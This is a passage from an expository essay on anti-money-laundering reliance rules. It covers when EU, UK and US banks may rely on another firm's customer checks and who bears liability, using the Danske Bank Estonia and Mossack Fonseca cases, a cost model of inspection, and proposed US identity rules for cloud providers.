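Article 48(3) makes one exception, which lets the Paris bank rely on its own branch or subsidiary in a listed country if three conditions are met. The information must come solely from an obliged entity in the same group. The other two conditions resemble FATF's for corporate groups. The group must apply common rules, which here must fully comply with the regulation or with equivalent foreign rules, and supervision must take place at group level.

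The exception applies only when EU firms rely on their own branches or subsidiaries in listed countries. A French subsidiary cannot use it to rely on a parent bank headquartered in such a country, even though both belong to the same group. It also does not let an EU firm rely on an unrelated local bank, however good that bank's reputation.

Local law can forbid a subsidiary to follow its group's rules or to send customer data abroad. Such a subsidiary seems to fail the condition on common rules. Article 17 of the regulation deals with such conflicts. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on group wide requirements and business wide risk assessment* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AMLA consulted on draft technical standards under that article and on group-wide requirements.

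### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under the new regulation, the Paris bank has to decide for itself whether the Toronto bank qualifies. The Commission can prevent reliance by listing Canada, but it has no procedure for certifying Canada as equivalent. If Canada is on no list, the Paris bank still has to consider the other conditions. Its supervisor may disagree with its conclusion after it has opened the accounts.

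The Commission's own discretion is also limited. It lists countries through delegated acts, secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block, as the Council did in 2019. *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission* confirmed that FATF's lists would remain the baseline under the 2024 rules. In practice, therefore, FATF evaluations, in which the EU is only one of many participants, will usually determine which countries' firms European banks cannot rely on.

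AMLA, which began work in 2025, can advise the Commission under Article 31 that a country poses a serious threat. If the Commission decides not to list the country, it must explain why. AMLA can also provide information for firms to use in individual cases, and Article 50 requires it to issue guidelines on reliance by July 10, 2027. These must cover the acceptable conditions for relying on another firm's information, the responsibilities of the firms involved, and how supervisors should approach reliance.

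AMLA appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026. The timetable in AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) runs to the middle of 2027 and does not include the Article 50 guidelines. It also omits the guidelines on money laundering risks outside the Union, which Article 32 requires by the same date and which would help a bank judge a foreign country.

AMLA has been late with other guidelines. Its guidelines on ongoing monitoring were due by July 10, 2026, but its own timetable scheduled the final text for the last quarter of the year. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, reported their publication on December 2. Banks may well have to start applying Article 48 without official advice on what "equivalent" means.

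#### FATF evaluations as evidence

The most detailed public evidence about a country is usually its mutual evaluation, a review by FATF or one of its regional bodies. A team of experts from other countries studies the law, visits the country, and interviews officials and firms. The team then rates technical compliance, meaning whether the law contains what each of the 40 Recommendations requires. It separately rates effectiveness in eleven areas, including how well supervisors oversee banks.

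For the Paris bank, the useful parts of Canada's report are those on customer due diligence, record-keeping, reliance and supervision. The overall result is less useful because it also reflects things like how often prosecutors bring money laundering cases. If Canada supervised its banks well but its lawyers badly, the Paris bank could reasonably rely on a Toronto bank but not on a Toronto law firm.

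A country's ratings for its laws and for their effectiveness can differ widely. In a review published in 2022, FATF found that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactorily written its standards into law, but that 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting the private sector to prevent money laundering. A bank that required good effectiveness ratings could therefore rely on firms in very few countries, while one that considered only the law could rely on firms in most. The regulation requires the relied-upon firm to actually apply equivalent checks, so the bank must pay some attention to practice, but the regulation sets no minimum rating.

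Evaluations also go out of date. In the previous round, roughly a decade could pass between full evaluations of a country, and FATF's current cycle is meant to take six years. Follow-up reports fill part of the gap, but they mostly track changes in the law.

Even expert evaluators have trouble attributing results when several authorities share the work. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's evaluation body, has launched a project on how to weigh EU-level measures when it evaluates an EU member state. This will matter more in 2028, when AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, begins to supervise 40 financial institutions directly. An evaluation of one member state's supervisor will then be less informative about some of the largest banks in that country.

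### Danske Bank in Estonia

Article 48 is based on the assumption that a firm with the right rules and a supervisor will usually make sound checks. The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had both. It was in the EU and subject to laws based on the Third Directive, and two national supervisors had responsibilities for it.

Danske acquired the business when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland in 2007, and it turned the Estonian part into a branch in 2008. The branch made money from accounts held by people and companies from outside Estonia, many connected with Russia and other former Soviet states. Some of the companies were British partnerships or offshore companies whose real owners were hard to identify.

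The Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated the branch at Danske's request. In September 2018 it reported that about 15,000 of these customers had moved roughly €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015. That figure covers all their payments, and nobody has established how much of the money was criminal. The investigators had by then examined some 6,200 customers, starting with those that showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority of them suspicious. They also suspected dozens of employees and agents of colluding with customers.

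Danske's Estonian branch kept its own computer system, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, so head office could not easily see what the branch was doing. Danske had planned to move the branch to the group's system but dropped the plan in 2008 because of the cost. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading business in the Baltic countries, warned head office about a British partnership. The partnership had filed accounts in Britain that showed no activity while large sums passed through its account at the branch.

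#### The two supervisors

The Estonian supervisor was responsible for checking the branch's compliance with anti-money-laundering law, and the Danish supervisor for the bank's overall management and controls. Both had early warnings in 2007, when an Estonian inspection criticized the business with foreign customers and Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor about suspected tax evasion and money laundering through the Estonian bank. The Danish supervisor passed the letter on to Danske, which replied that it had found no problem.

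In 2012 and 2013 the Estonian supervisor raised its concerns with the Danish supervisor, which again asked Danske and received assurances. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch twice in 2014, found serious and systematic breaches, and in 2015 ordered the bank to correct them. Danske had closed most of the accounts by the end of that year, about eight years after the first warnings.

In 2018 the Danish supervisor issued eight orders and eight reprimands, and required Danske to hold additional capital, eventually 10 billion kroner (about $1.5 billion). Estonia's supervisor ordered the branch to close in February 2019. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, investigated whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law. In April 2019 its governing board, whose voting members were national supervisors, rejected a proposed finding against the two.

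The largest penalties came from criminal and securities authorities. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2.06 billion, with credit for some of its payments to other authorities. It settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for $413 million and with Danish prosecutors for about 4.7 billion kroner. The bank put the combined cost after credits at about 15.3 billion kroner, a little over $2 billion.

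#### What the case says about reliance

Danske's failure in Estonia was one of branch control and correspondent banking, not of reliance in the strict sense. A branch is part of the bank that owns it, so when Danske's head office trusted its Estonian staff, it was failing to supervise its own employees rather than relying on another firm's check.

As correspondents, the American banks that handled the branch's dollar payments had to check Danske and monitor the payments, as the New York bank must do with the Nairobi bank. About $160 billion passed through US banks for the branch's foreign customers. Danske admitted that it had misled these banks about the customers and the branch's controls. JPMorgan Chase ended its relationship with the branch in 2013, but Deutsche Bank continued until 2015. In 2020 New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly for failures in its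 dealings with the branch.

Still, the case is a fair test of the assumption behind equivalence. If a Helsinki bank had wanted to rely on the branch's check of a customer in 2012, the formal conditions would have given it no reason to refuse. It would have found a registered bank in an EU country, with the right legal duties and a supervisor. If Finnish law let banks rely on one another at home, the Third Directive required it to accept checks by banks in Estonia too.

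The 2024 regulation would treat such a branch slightly differently, because the Helsinki bank would have to establish that the branch actually applied the rules. But the duty to consider geographical risk in Article 48(2) covers only third countries, as does the European Commission's list, so neither applies to a firm in Tallinn. The presumption that every member state's system works is hard to reconcile with the Commission's admission in 2020 that member states were not applying the rules in a fully coherent way.

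The Helsinki bank would have learned more from a sample of the branch's files than from any country rating. It could have asked who owned ten of the British partnerships and then looked up their accounts in the public register, much as Wilkinson did. The scandal shows that a bank with legal duties and a supervisor can still make very bad checks for years, and that a relying firm can miss this if it looks only at the country. One scandal can't show how often supervised banks make bad checks, since banks that make good ones rarely attract attention.

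The case also bears on the exception for branches and subsidiaries in listed countries, which depends on the parent's control. Danske had the legal right to control its Estonian branch, but the two did not share a computer system, and for a long time head office asked little about where the branch's profits came from. A group supervisor assessing compliance with Article 48(3) would have to check not only the policy manual but also whether head office could open a customer's file and understand it.

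### Country lists and case-by-case judgment

A country list gives every firm the same answer at almost no cost. A small payment company in Lisbon can check a list, but it cannot study the laws of forty countries, read their evaluations and follow changes in their supervisors' budgets. Supervisors can also easily tell whether a firm obeyed, and the listed country has a reason to reform.

The simplest objection to a list is that it treats all the firms in a country alike. It would rule out reliance on the best bank in a weak system but allow reliance on the Estonian branch. Lists are also slow, and politics affects them. In March 2019 the Council rejected the list of 23 countries that the Commission had announced in February, although those countries had not become safer in between. The governments' complaint about procedure was reasonable, but a bank still needed to know whether it could trust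 a firm in one of those countries.

A bank that sees Canada on a positive list may stop asking questions about the Toronto bank. With a negative list, a bank may treat every unlisted country as approved, even though the Commission has made no such finding. But a negative list at least leaves the bank formally responsible for judging whatever the list doesn't settle.

Judging case by case lets a bank consider facts that a list leaves out. The Paris bank can look at the Toronto bank's own record and find out how often the Canadian supervisor inspects it. It can accept Canadian banks while refusing Canadian notaries. It can stop relying on a firm the day after a scandal, without waiting for Brussels to act.

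But the bank making the judgment wants the customer's business, and a favorable conclusion saves it money. Two banks could also reach opposite conclusions about the Toronto bank from the same evidence. And the most important evidence may be confidential, since supervisors rarely publish their inspection reports. This problem is worst for small firms, which have the most to gain from using someone else's check but are the least able to judge its quality.

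Some banks will respond by not relying on foreign firms at all. If a supervisor can decide years later that a foreign system was never equivalent, a bank may think it cheaper to repeat the check than to defend skipping it. A cloud provider would have even less information for judging equivalence, because FATF does not evaluate how countries regulate cloud companies.

The EU's combination of a negative list and individual judgment seems better than either alone. The list removes some of the worst risks with little effort, and the relying firm has to examine the rest. This second step is the weak point because the regulation sets a standard for it but provides no common source of evidence about individual firms. AMLA could improve this through the Article 50 guidelines, for example by specifying how many files a relying firm should sample and which parts of a FATF evaluation it should read.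 It could also require the same sampling for firms inside the Union, where the law currently requires the least scrutiny of a country's supervision.

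## The records and liability that stay with the relying firm

Even if the Toronto bank qualifies under Article 48, the Paris bank must still obtain the customer information the Toronto bank holds, and it may have to prove years later that someone made the check. Article 49 of the same European Union regulation sets out what the two banks must exchange and agree on.

### Information, copies and the written agreement

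Under Article 49(1), the Paris bank must obtain all necessary information on the customer's identity and beneficial owners, and on the purpose of the relationship.

Article 49(2) deals with the evidence behind those findings. The Paris bank has to take "all necessary steps" to ensure that the Toronto bank will provide the following on request:

- copies of the information it collected to identify the customer
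- the documents or other trustworthy sources it used to verify the identities of the company and its beneficial owners, including data from electronic identification
- anything it collected about the purpose of the relationship

FATF asks a bank only to take "adequate steps to satisfy" itself that copies will come. The European wording is a little stricter because it requires all necessary steps. A bank that had asked once and received an assurance might pass FATF's test, but it would have trouble claiming to have met the European one.

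The Toronto bank has to deliver both the information and the copies without delay, and within five working days at most. Article 49 doesn't repeat FATF's requirement that the relying bank get the basic information immediately, so on its own it would let the Paris bank wait until the following week for the investor's name. But Article 23 separately requires a bank to verify its customer and the beneficial owners before the relationship begins. Where the risk is low, the bank may finish verifying them while it sets up the relationship. It may also open the account early if it blocks all transactions until it has finished. A slow answer from Toronto can therefore delay the customer by a week, but it shouldn't lead the Paris bank to move money for someone it hasn't identified.

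The regulation makes the relied-upon firm responsible for meeting the five-day deadline, but EU law cannot impose a duty on a bank in Toronto. The deadline becomes a contractual obligation through the written agreement required by Article 49(4), in which the two firms must specify how the information and documents will be sent. Companies in the same group can use an internal group procedure instead if they meet the group conditions in Article 48. Recommendation 17 doesn't expressly require a written contract.

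A sensible agreement would go further than Article 49 requires. Article 26 makes the Paris bank update its customer files at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. The Toronto bank has no duty to tell the Paris bank that the investor has sold their stake, so the agreement should create one. It should also cover the closing of the company's Toronto account, because the Toronto bank may destroy its file a few years later, while the Paris account is still open. The easiest solution is for the Paris bank to demand all the copies as soon as either relationship ends.

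The Paris bank may also have to repeat some of the work. If the company has to appear in an EU register of beneficial owners, Article 23 requires valid proof of registration or a recently issued extract at the start of each new relationship. An extract held in Toronto since 2019 may not be recent enough. Article 24 requires banks to report mismatches between that register and their own information, normally within 14 calendar days. Article 48 permits reliance only for identity, ownership and purpose, so this duty seems to stay with the Paris bank, which can't perform it without checking the register.

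### Files that cannot leave the country

Two banks can each obey their own country's law and still be unable to do what Article 49 requires. Suppose the Paris bank relies on a bank in New York instead of Toronto. According to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the US government's continuously updated online text of the rule, a US bank has to keep only a description of the passport it looked at, giving the document's type, number, place of issue and dates. It can discard this description five years after writing it, even if the customer still has an account.

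The US Treasury and the banking regulators did this deliberately when they adopted the rule in 2003. Banks had complained about the cost of storing copies, and some worried that keeping photographs of borrowers would expose them to accusations of discrimination. But under the rule, a Paris bank that asks for evidence in the sixth year might receive a name, a date of birth and an address, with nothing to show how anyone verified them. American banks may keep copies voluntarily, so the Paris bank can solve this problem by requiring them to do so in the agreement.

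Secrecy laws are harder to overcome by contract. Under Swiss law, for example, bank employees who reveal client information face up to three years in prison. The client can waive this protection, so the Geneva private bank that introduced the daughter to a London bank would first ask her to sign a consent form. When the client is a company, its signature may not be enough, because data protection law protects individuals and the file contains the founder's and the investor's passports.

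If a foreign bank wants to rely on the Paris bank, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the Paris bank to have a legal ground for disclosing the data, and usually a further safeguard for sending it outside the Union. That safeguard may be a European Commission decision that the other country protects personal data adequately, or a set of standard contract clauses. These rules seldom forbid the transfer outright, but somebody must work out the legal basis beforehand. A bank that first thinks about it when the request arrives will probably miss a five-day deadline.

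Consent also has a weakness as a basis for reliance, because under the GDPR a person can withdraw it at any time. A person whom the authorities have begun to investigate has the most reason to withdraw it, so the relying bank could lose access to the documents just when its supervisor asks for them.

Foreigners register large numbers of companies in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a Caribbean territory, and the firms that set up these companies often get their customers from lawyers and bankers abroad. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Mitigating Risks with Introduced Business Relationships*, guidance for firms that depend on such introductions, lists among the risks an introducer who refuses to hand over information "based on assertions of their domestic privacy laws". The word "assertions" seems apt, because an introducer with a bad file has a strong motive to claim that a privacy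 law prevents disclosure, and the BVI firm would need a lawyer in the introducer's country to check the claim.

The relying firm can protect itself by requesting a few complete files before it starts, or by copying everything at the outset, as the Basel Committee wanted in 2001. It can also avoid countries whose secrecy laws might stop the files from being sent. Annex III of the EU regulation treats strict corporate or banking secrecy as a sign of higher risk, but only where it keeps customer information from the authorities. A country could let its banks answer every question from the police and still forbid them to send a copy of a customer's passport to a firm abroad, so the absence of this risk sign doesn't show that the relying firm could get the files under Article 49.

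Local law can still be an obstacle within a single corporate group. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* encourages US banks to identify customers at their foreign offices the same way they do at home, except where this would conflict with local law.

### Who answers for a bad check

Retained liability is the rule that the relying firm answers for a failed check even though another firm made it. Article 48(1) uses FATF's term, leaving "ultimate responsibility" with the relying firm. If the Toronto bank never verified the investor's identity, the French supervisor treats the Paris bank as having failed to verify it. The written agreement is no defense, though it might help the Paris bank recover some of its losses from the Toronto bank.

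The natural reading of Article 48 is that the Paris bank has the same liability as if its own staff had done the same work, with the same care or lack of it. The rule doesn't make the bank answerable for everything the customer does. Customer due diligence is a set of steps, and if the Toronto bank took them all properly but was fooled by a good forgery, neither bank has failed to meet a requirement.

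#### Consent in the British rule

Regulation 17 of Britain's 2007 rules said more bluntly than FATF does that the relying firm "remains liable for any failure to apply such measures". It also required the other firm to consent to being relied on. Without that condition, a law firm could have learned after a scandal that several banks it had never dealt with had been relying on its customer files.

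The current British rule is regulation 39 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017). It keeps the sentence on liability almost word for word but no longer mentions consent. Instead, the relying firm must immediately obtain all the information it needs and enter into arrangements that let it get copies from the other firm immediately on request and require that firm to keep them for the statutory period. In practice the other firm still has to agree, because the arrangements need both firms, and it has to agree to more than in 2007, when consent alone was enough.

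British and EU law are also diverging on which countries are acceptable. Since June 30, 2026, regulation 39 has barred reliance only on firms in countries on FATF's black list, for which FATF has issued a call for action. A London bank may therefore consider relying on a firm in a grey-listed country, while the Paris bank will have to refuse that firm once the Commission has listed the country under the new regulation. The amended sentence in regulation 39 still defines "high-risk third country", a term it no longer uses.

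#### The American shield

A US bank can escape liability altogether. Paragraph (a)(6) of the American rule lets it rely on another financial institution, including an affiliate, for any part of its customer identification program. The two must share the customer, and the bank has to meet three conditions:

1. The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
2. The other institution is subject to an anti-money-laundering program rule and has a federal functional regulator, such as one of the federal banking agencies.
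3. The other institution signs a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and that it, or its agent, will carry out the agreed parts of the bank's identification program.

The rule does not cover liability for mistakes, but the notice with which the Treasury and the regulators adopted it does. The bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure if the bank can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it holds the contracts and certifications. If any condition is not met, the bank is solely responsible for identifying the customer.

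An example in FinCEN's guidance shows that a bank's responsibility for mistakes depends on whether it treats another bank as its agent or relies on it under paragraph (a)(6). One bank issues a credit card, and another markets it and deals with the applicants. If the second bank identifies applicants as the issuer's agent, the issuer is responsible for its mistakes. If the issuer instead relies on the second bank under paragraph (a)(6), it is not responsible for those mistakes, provided that the cardholder is a customer of both banks and the required paperwork is complete. This is so even though the same employees may examine the same driver's licenses under either arrangement.

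This appears to depart from Recommendation 17, under which the relying firm always keeps ultimate responsibility. The American arrangement is easier to defend than it sounds, because both institutions have a federal regulator. If the second bank does its work badly, an American regulator can take action against it directly. The notice adds that the regulators expect to share information and cooperate in checking that institutions meet the conditions.

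That defense doesn't cover reliance on foreign firms. The Toronto bank has a Canadian supervisor, so a New York bank can't rely on it under paragraph (a)(6). The same is probably true of the New York bank's subsidiary in London, since the identification rule doesn't apply to any part of a bank outside the United States. The New York bank could engage the Toronto bank as its agent, but would then be responsible for everything the agent did. The other two systems let a bank rely on foreign firms but keep it liable for their mistakes.

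The shield also covers less than European reliance does. A customer identification program consists of verifying identity, keeping the records, checking the customer against any government list of suspected terrorists designated for this purpose, and telling the customer why the bank is asking for information. It doesn't include finding out the purpose of the account, which FATF and the EU allow a bank to take from another firm's file.

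### When liability leads a bank to inspect

Retained liability is supposed to make a bank care about the quality of a customer check that another firm did. Whether it does depends on a few quantities, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

A bank can check a new corporate customer itself for €400, and 1 in 100 of its checks is badly wrong. It can instead rely on a foreign bank for €50 per customer, which covers the agreement and file handling, but 3 in 100 of the foreign bank's checks are badly wrong. It can also rely on the foreign bank and send someone each year to inspect a sample of files and insist on corrections. These visits cost €20,000 a year, or €100 for each of the 200 customers the foreign bank introduces annually, and reduce the badly wrong checks to 1.5 in 100. The supervisor discovers 1 in 20 bad checks.

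The expected cost of each method is then:

cost of the check + (chance it is wrong × chance of discovery × penalty)

If the penalty is €400,000, for example, reliance without inspection costs €50 + (0.03 × 0.05 × €400,000), or €650 per customer. The table compares the methods at three penalty levels.

| Penalty for each bad check discovered | Bank's own check | Reliance alone | Reliance with inspection |
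|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €420 | €110 | €180 |
| €400,000 | €600 | €650 | €450 |
| €2,000,000 | €1,400 | €3,050 | €1,650 |

With the small penalty, the bank does best to accept the foreign file without looking too closely, because full liability costs it little. With the middle penalty, it does better to inspect the file. With the largest, it does best to check the customer itself, because the 0.5 percentage points of extra error that remain after inspection cost too much.

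Inspection costs €100 per customer and reduces the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, so it pays for itself once 0.015 × 0.05 × the penalty exceeds €100, which happens at a penalty of about €133,000. The bank's own check costs €250 more than inspected reliance and reduces the error rate by another 0.5 percentage points, so it pays for itself once the penalty exceeds €1 million. If the bank expects to earn only €1,000 from the customer, every method costs more than that at the largest penalty, and the bank has a reason to turn the customer away. Correspondent banks did something similar when they closed accounts for whole regions.

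Raising the penalty therefore improves the relying firm's behavior only up to a point. Past that point, the firm stops relying on foreign checks, and the customer has to produce the same documents again.

Whether inspection is worthwhile depends as much on the number of customers introduced as on the penalty. If the foreign bank introduced 10 customers a year instead of 200, the same visits would cost €2,000 per customer, which no penalty in the table would justify. At the €400,000 penalty, the relying bank would go back to checking customers itself, at €600 each. Inspection therefore makes sense for a bank with one large introducer, but hardly ever for a bank with forty small ones.

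The example generously assumes that the bank knows the foreign bank's error rate. If it knows only that the rate is between 1 and 10 percent, reliance without inspection costs between €250 and €2,050 at the middle penalty, against €600 for the bank's own check. A compliance officer will probably repeat the check, because accepting a bad file could end a career, while saving €350 on a good one would bring little credit. Errors also come in clusters, which averages don't show. A foreign bank with a bad procedure will get many files wrong in the same way, as Danske's Estonian branch did, so the relying bank could take its losses all at once.

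Under the American shield, a bank that relies reasonably pays no penalty, so reliance costs €50 per customer whatever the penalty is. Inspection is then a waste of money unless the bank needs it to show that its reliance was reasonable. Under FinCEN's guidance, for example, a bank relying on a check made before the identification rule existed could show this by reviewing the other institution's procedures. If examiners also expected the bank to sample files, reliance would cost €150 per customer, still €250 less than doing its own check. Demanding conditions can therefore produce as much inspection as a large fine does without driving banks away from reliance, while easy conditions lead banks only to collect annual certificates.

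### Mossack Fonseca's unknown owners

Mossack Fonseca was a Panamanian law firm that set up and maintained offshore companies. It seldom communicated with their owners. Bankers, lawyers and wealth managers in other countries brought it the business, and it depended on them to know who the owners were. This is much closer to reliance in the strict sense than the Danske case, because the intermediaries were separate firms with their own relationships with the owners.

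In April 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the Panama Papers, based on 11.5 million of the firm's documents. A second leak, of documents from 2016 and 2017, gives a better idea of what the firm knew. According to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, the firm discovered the theft of its data in March 2016. Two months later it still couldn't identify the owners of about 28,000 companies, including more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the BVI and 75 percent of its 10,500 active companies in Panama.

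The firm supposedly knew the owners of only 204 of its 14,086 companies in Seychelles. This figure is even more striking than the other two, but it calls for more caution. The firm had 5,379 active companies there in April 2016, so if the larger total is right, it must include many that were no longer active.

Mossack Fonseca's lawyer told ICIJ's partners that the firm regarded the lawyers, bankers and accountants as its clients, not the people behind the companies. On that view, the firm always knew what it was required to know. Provider A takes much the same position when it records provider B as its customer and doesn't ask about the X-ray company. The New York correspondent bank is allowed to treat the Nairobi bank this way because the law defines its customer as the other bank and gives it a separate set of duties. No such rule applied to Mossack Fonseca. The law required it to identify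 the owners of the companies it set up, and at most allowed it to use somebody else's work to do so.

The firm's staff spent the following year asking intermediaries for papers that should have been available on request. A Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the companies replied in March 2017 that a client had disappeared. The firm's emails indicate that someone there suggested that a Uruguayan accountant handwrite and backdate an ownership document. He refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would easily expose it.

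A senior director wrote in an internal email that letting certain third parties vouch for clients was a "gray area" and could breach Seychelles law. The Seychelles authorities later audited the local office and found that it had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations. They also found that it did not regularly monitor high-risk clients with political connections, a duty that no intermediary could have taken over.

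#### The fine

EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers* notes that BVI law at the time allowed company service providers to leave the checking of owners to banks, law firms and others overseas. Mossack Fonseca's offense was in how it relied on them. ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation* (2016) reports that the BVI's Financial Services Commission fined the firm $440,000 in November 2016 for eight breaches, after a six-month investigation with on-site inspections. BVI Finance's *Government of the British Virgin Islands Statement on Enforcement Action* (2016) confirms the amount and attributes the fine to failures in record keeping, risk assessment and updating customer information.

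The provisions Mossack Fonseca broke included the reliance rule, section 31 of the British Virgin Islands' code of practice, according to *BVI levies largest ever fine on Mossack Fonseca* (Hamblin, 2016). A later revision of the code, the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Code of Practice* (2020), titles that section "Reliance on third parties".

This was the largest fine the BVI had ever imposed, and the fourth penalty for Mossack Fonseca there since 2012. The anti-corruption group Transparency International called it a token gesture. The amount per company supports that view. The firm couldn't name the owners of roughly 20,000 active BVI companies, so the fine came to about $22 for each, probably less than it would have cost to obtain and verify one owner's identity. The regulator did not calculate the fine that way, and some of the breaches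 had nothing to do with missing names. But a firm that considered only the fine would have been in the top row of the table, where the cheapest course is to accept what the intermediary offers without question.

Lost business cost the firm much more. Banks began refusing payments to it, clients moved their companies elsewhere, and it closed in 2018. Those losses followed from a leak, though, which regulators had not planned and firms would not have budgeted for. Retained liability had been part of the system all along, but three earlier penalties had not persuaded the firm to find out whose companies it was running.

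#### The rule changes

The most important change to the BVI's reliance rules took effect on January 1, 2016, shortly before the Panama Papers (Mondaq, *Changes To The BVI Anti-Money Laundering Regime*, November 2015). It required a company's registered agent in the BVI, which was Mossack Fonseca's role, to hold its own record of each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, home address and nationality. The introducer could keep the passport copies and other detailed evidence, provided that it would supply them on request without delay.

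That brought the territory close to FATF's division between information the relying firm gets at once and documents it can ask for later. Agents had until the end of 2016 to collect the details for companies that already existed. So when Mossack Fonseca couldn't name most of its companies' owners in May 2016, it hadn't yet missed the new deadline for its older companies. The deadline may explain some of the panic in its emails.

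The territory's rules now also address whether the introducer will keep its promises. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (2018) have separate provisions on a written agreement with the third party and an obligation to test the relationship. Further amendments took effect on October 15, 2024, and Walkers' *Updates to the British Virgin Islands Anti-Money Laundering regime* advised firms to review their procedures in light of new guidance on introduced business.

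A duty to test requires the relying firm to inspect even where the expected penalty is too small to make inspection worthwhile. It also gives the regulator something simpler to look for, because an inspector can ask for last year's test results without first finding an owner whom nobody identified.

### How often firms rely on each other

Good figures on the use of reliance are scarce. In its guidance on introductions, the BVI Financial Services Commission reports that almost 30 percent of the territory's trust and company service providers use introduced business, and that some get all their business that way. It counts only cases in which the firm relies on the introducer for customer due diligence information, which excludes introducers who only recommend a client.

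Reliance suits the BVI's company service providers unusually well, however, because they sell to foreigners they may never meet, through professionals who already know those customers. A bank in Lyon whose customers live in Lyon has much less use for another firm's file. If only three in ten of the BVI firms use reliance, the share among ordinary banks could easily be lower, though the BVI figure can't establish that.

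Firms want to be able to rely on customer checks done by others, and many commenters asked for this when the American agencies were writing their rule. Some pointed out that a person with a credit card from one company in a group, a mortgage from a second and a brokerage account with a third would have to prove their identity three times.

In *The correlation of Financial Action Task Force recommendations* (2025), Sultan, Mohamed and colleagues examined why firms hesitate to rely on other firms' customer checks. They interviewed 25 compliance officers from financial institutions and their regulators, and found Recommendation 17 restrictive, contradictory, time-consuming and seriously lacking in standardization. They also concluded that it hindered digital account opening, international banking and the use of new financial technology, and suggested that FATF revisit it.

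Twenty-five interviews can show what bothers people in the trade, but not how many banks avoid reliance or which complaint matters most. Compliance officers also have an interest in lighter rules. Still, the complaints fit the way the system works. An identity-checking company without anti-money-laundering duties can't be a relied-upon firm, however good its software is, which explains the complaint about technology. The rules also lack standardization, so a bank that relied on firms in several countries could face different ownership thresholds and retention periods and, under American rules, a file with no copy of the passport.

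The BVI guidance describes what can go wrong after a firm decides to rely on an introducer. The introducer may send thorough information at first and poorer information later, provide illegible scans, or abandon the relationship without updating anything. Each problem raises either the error rate or the cost of inspection, which pushes a careful firm back toward making its own checks.

The guidance also mentions firms that get every customer from introducers. One possible explanation is that the agreements, test visits and legal advice on foreign privacy law cost about the same for five customers as for five hundred. A firm that has paid for them therefore has good reason to bring in as many customers as possible through the same introducer. A firm that expects only a handful will find it cheaper to ask for the passports itself.

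## Whether foreign cloud providers have comparable duties and supervisors

Provider A supplies some of the chips that the X-ray company rents from provider B. Under a rule modeled on Recommendation 17, A could rely on B's check of the company only if the law in B's country required that check and an authority supervised B.

FATF does not count cloud companies among the businesses that must check their customers, so any such duty has to come from another kind of law, usually cybersecurity law or export controls. The United States has tried both. It proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2024 but appears never to have finished the rule. In November 2026 it adopted an export rule that requires some providers to find out where their customers are based.

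### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule in 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, aimed mainly at hackers. A hacker could rent an American server under a false name, attack someone from it, and move to another server before investigators caught up. If the hacker had rented it through a foreign reseller that kept no customer records, a court order would produce nothing useful.

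The proposal required every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to have a written customer identification program (CIP), a term that American bank rules also use. It covered everything from free trials to the rental of whole physical machines, as well as proxy and content delivery services. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it had no minimum size.

A provider would have had to collect at least the following from every prospective customer, American or foreign:

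- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer used or managed the account

The provider would then have worked out which customers were foreign and verified only their identities and those of foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who met FinCEN's test of having substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent. If the X-ray company were Canadian, an American provider would have had to verify the identities of the company, its founder and the investor behind the holding company. It could have used any method, with or without documents, that gave it a reasonable belief about who they were. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

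The minimum list covered identity and ownership but not the customer's purpose in using the machines, which Recommendation 10 also includes. Providers would have had to keep the records for only two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, whereas FATF's minimum for banks is five years. A relying firm that asked for the evidence in the third year might have found that the provider had lawfully deleted it.

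Supervision was the least developed part of the proposal. Providers would have reported to the Commerce Department on their programs and let it inspect a written description of them, and the department could have pointed out shortcomings. But the department was still asking the public whether it should approve every program, require audits, or make providers report warning signs of malicious activity. A foreign authority judging whether American cloud supervision was as good as its own would have had little to examine.

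The exemptions would have caused a further problem for reliance. A provider could have applied to exempt itself, a type of account or customer, or one of its foreign resellers. It would have had to describe in writing how it used security best practices to deter abuse. If the Secretary of Commerce had accepted this, the identification duty would no longer have applied. An exempt provider could therefore have complied fully with American law and still had no customer file for anyone else to rely on. The exemptions may still have been reasonable for catching hackers, since a provider that quickly spots an attack may do more good than one that collects copies of passports.

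### Resellers inside and outside the United States

The proposal treated US resellers as providers, so each would need its own identification program. To spare small firms some work, it let a US reseller "reference, use, rely on, or adopt" a provider's program by agreement with that provider.

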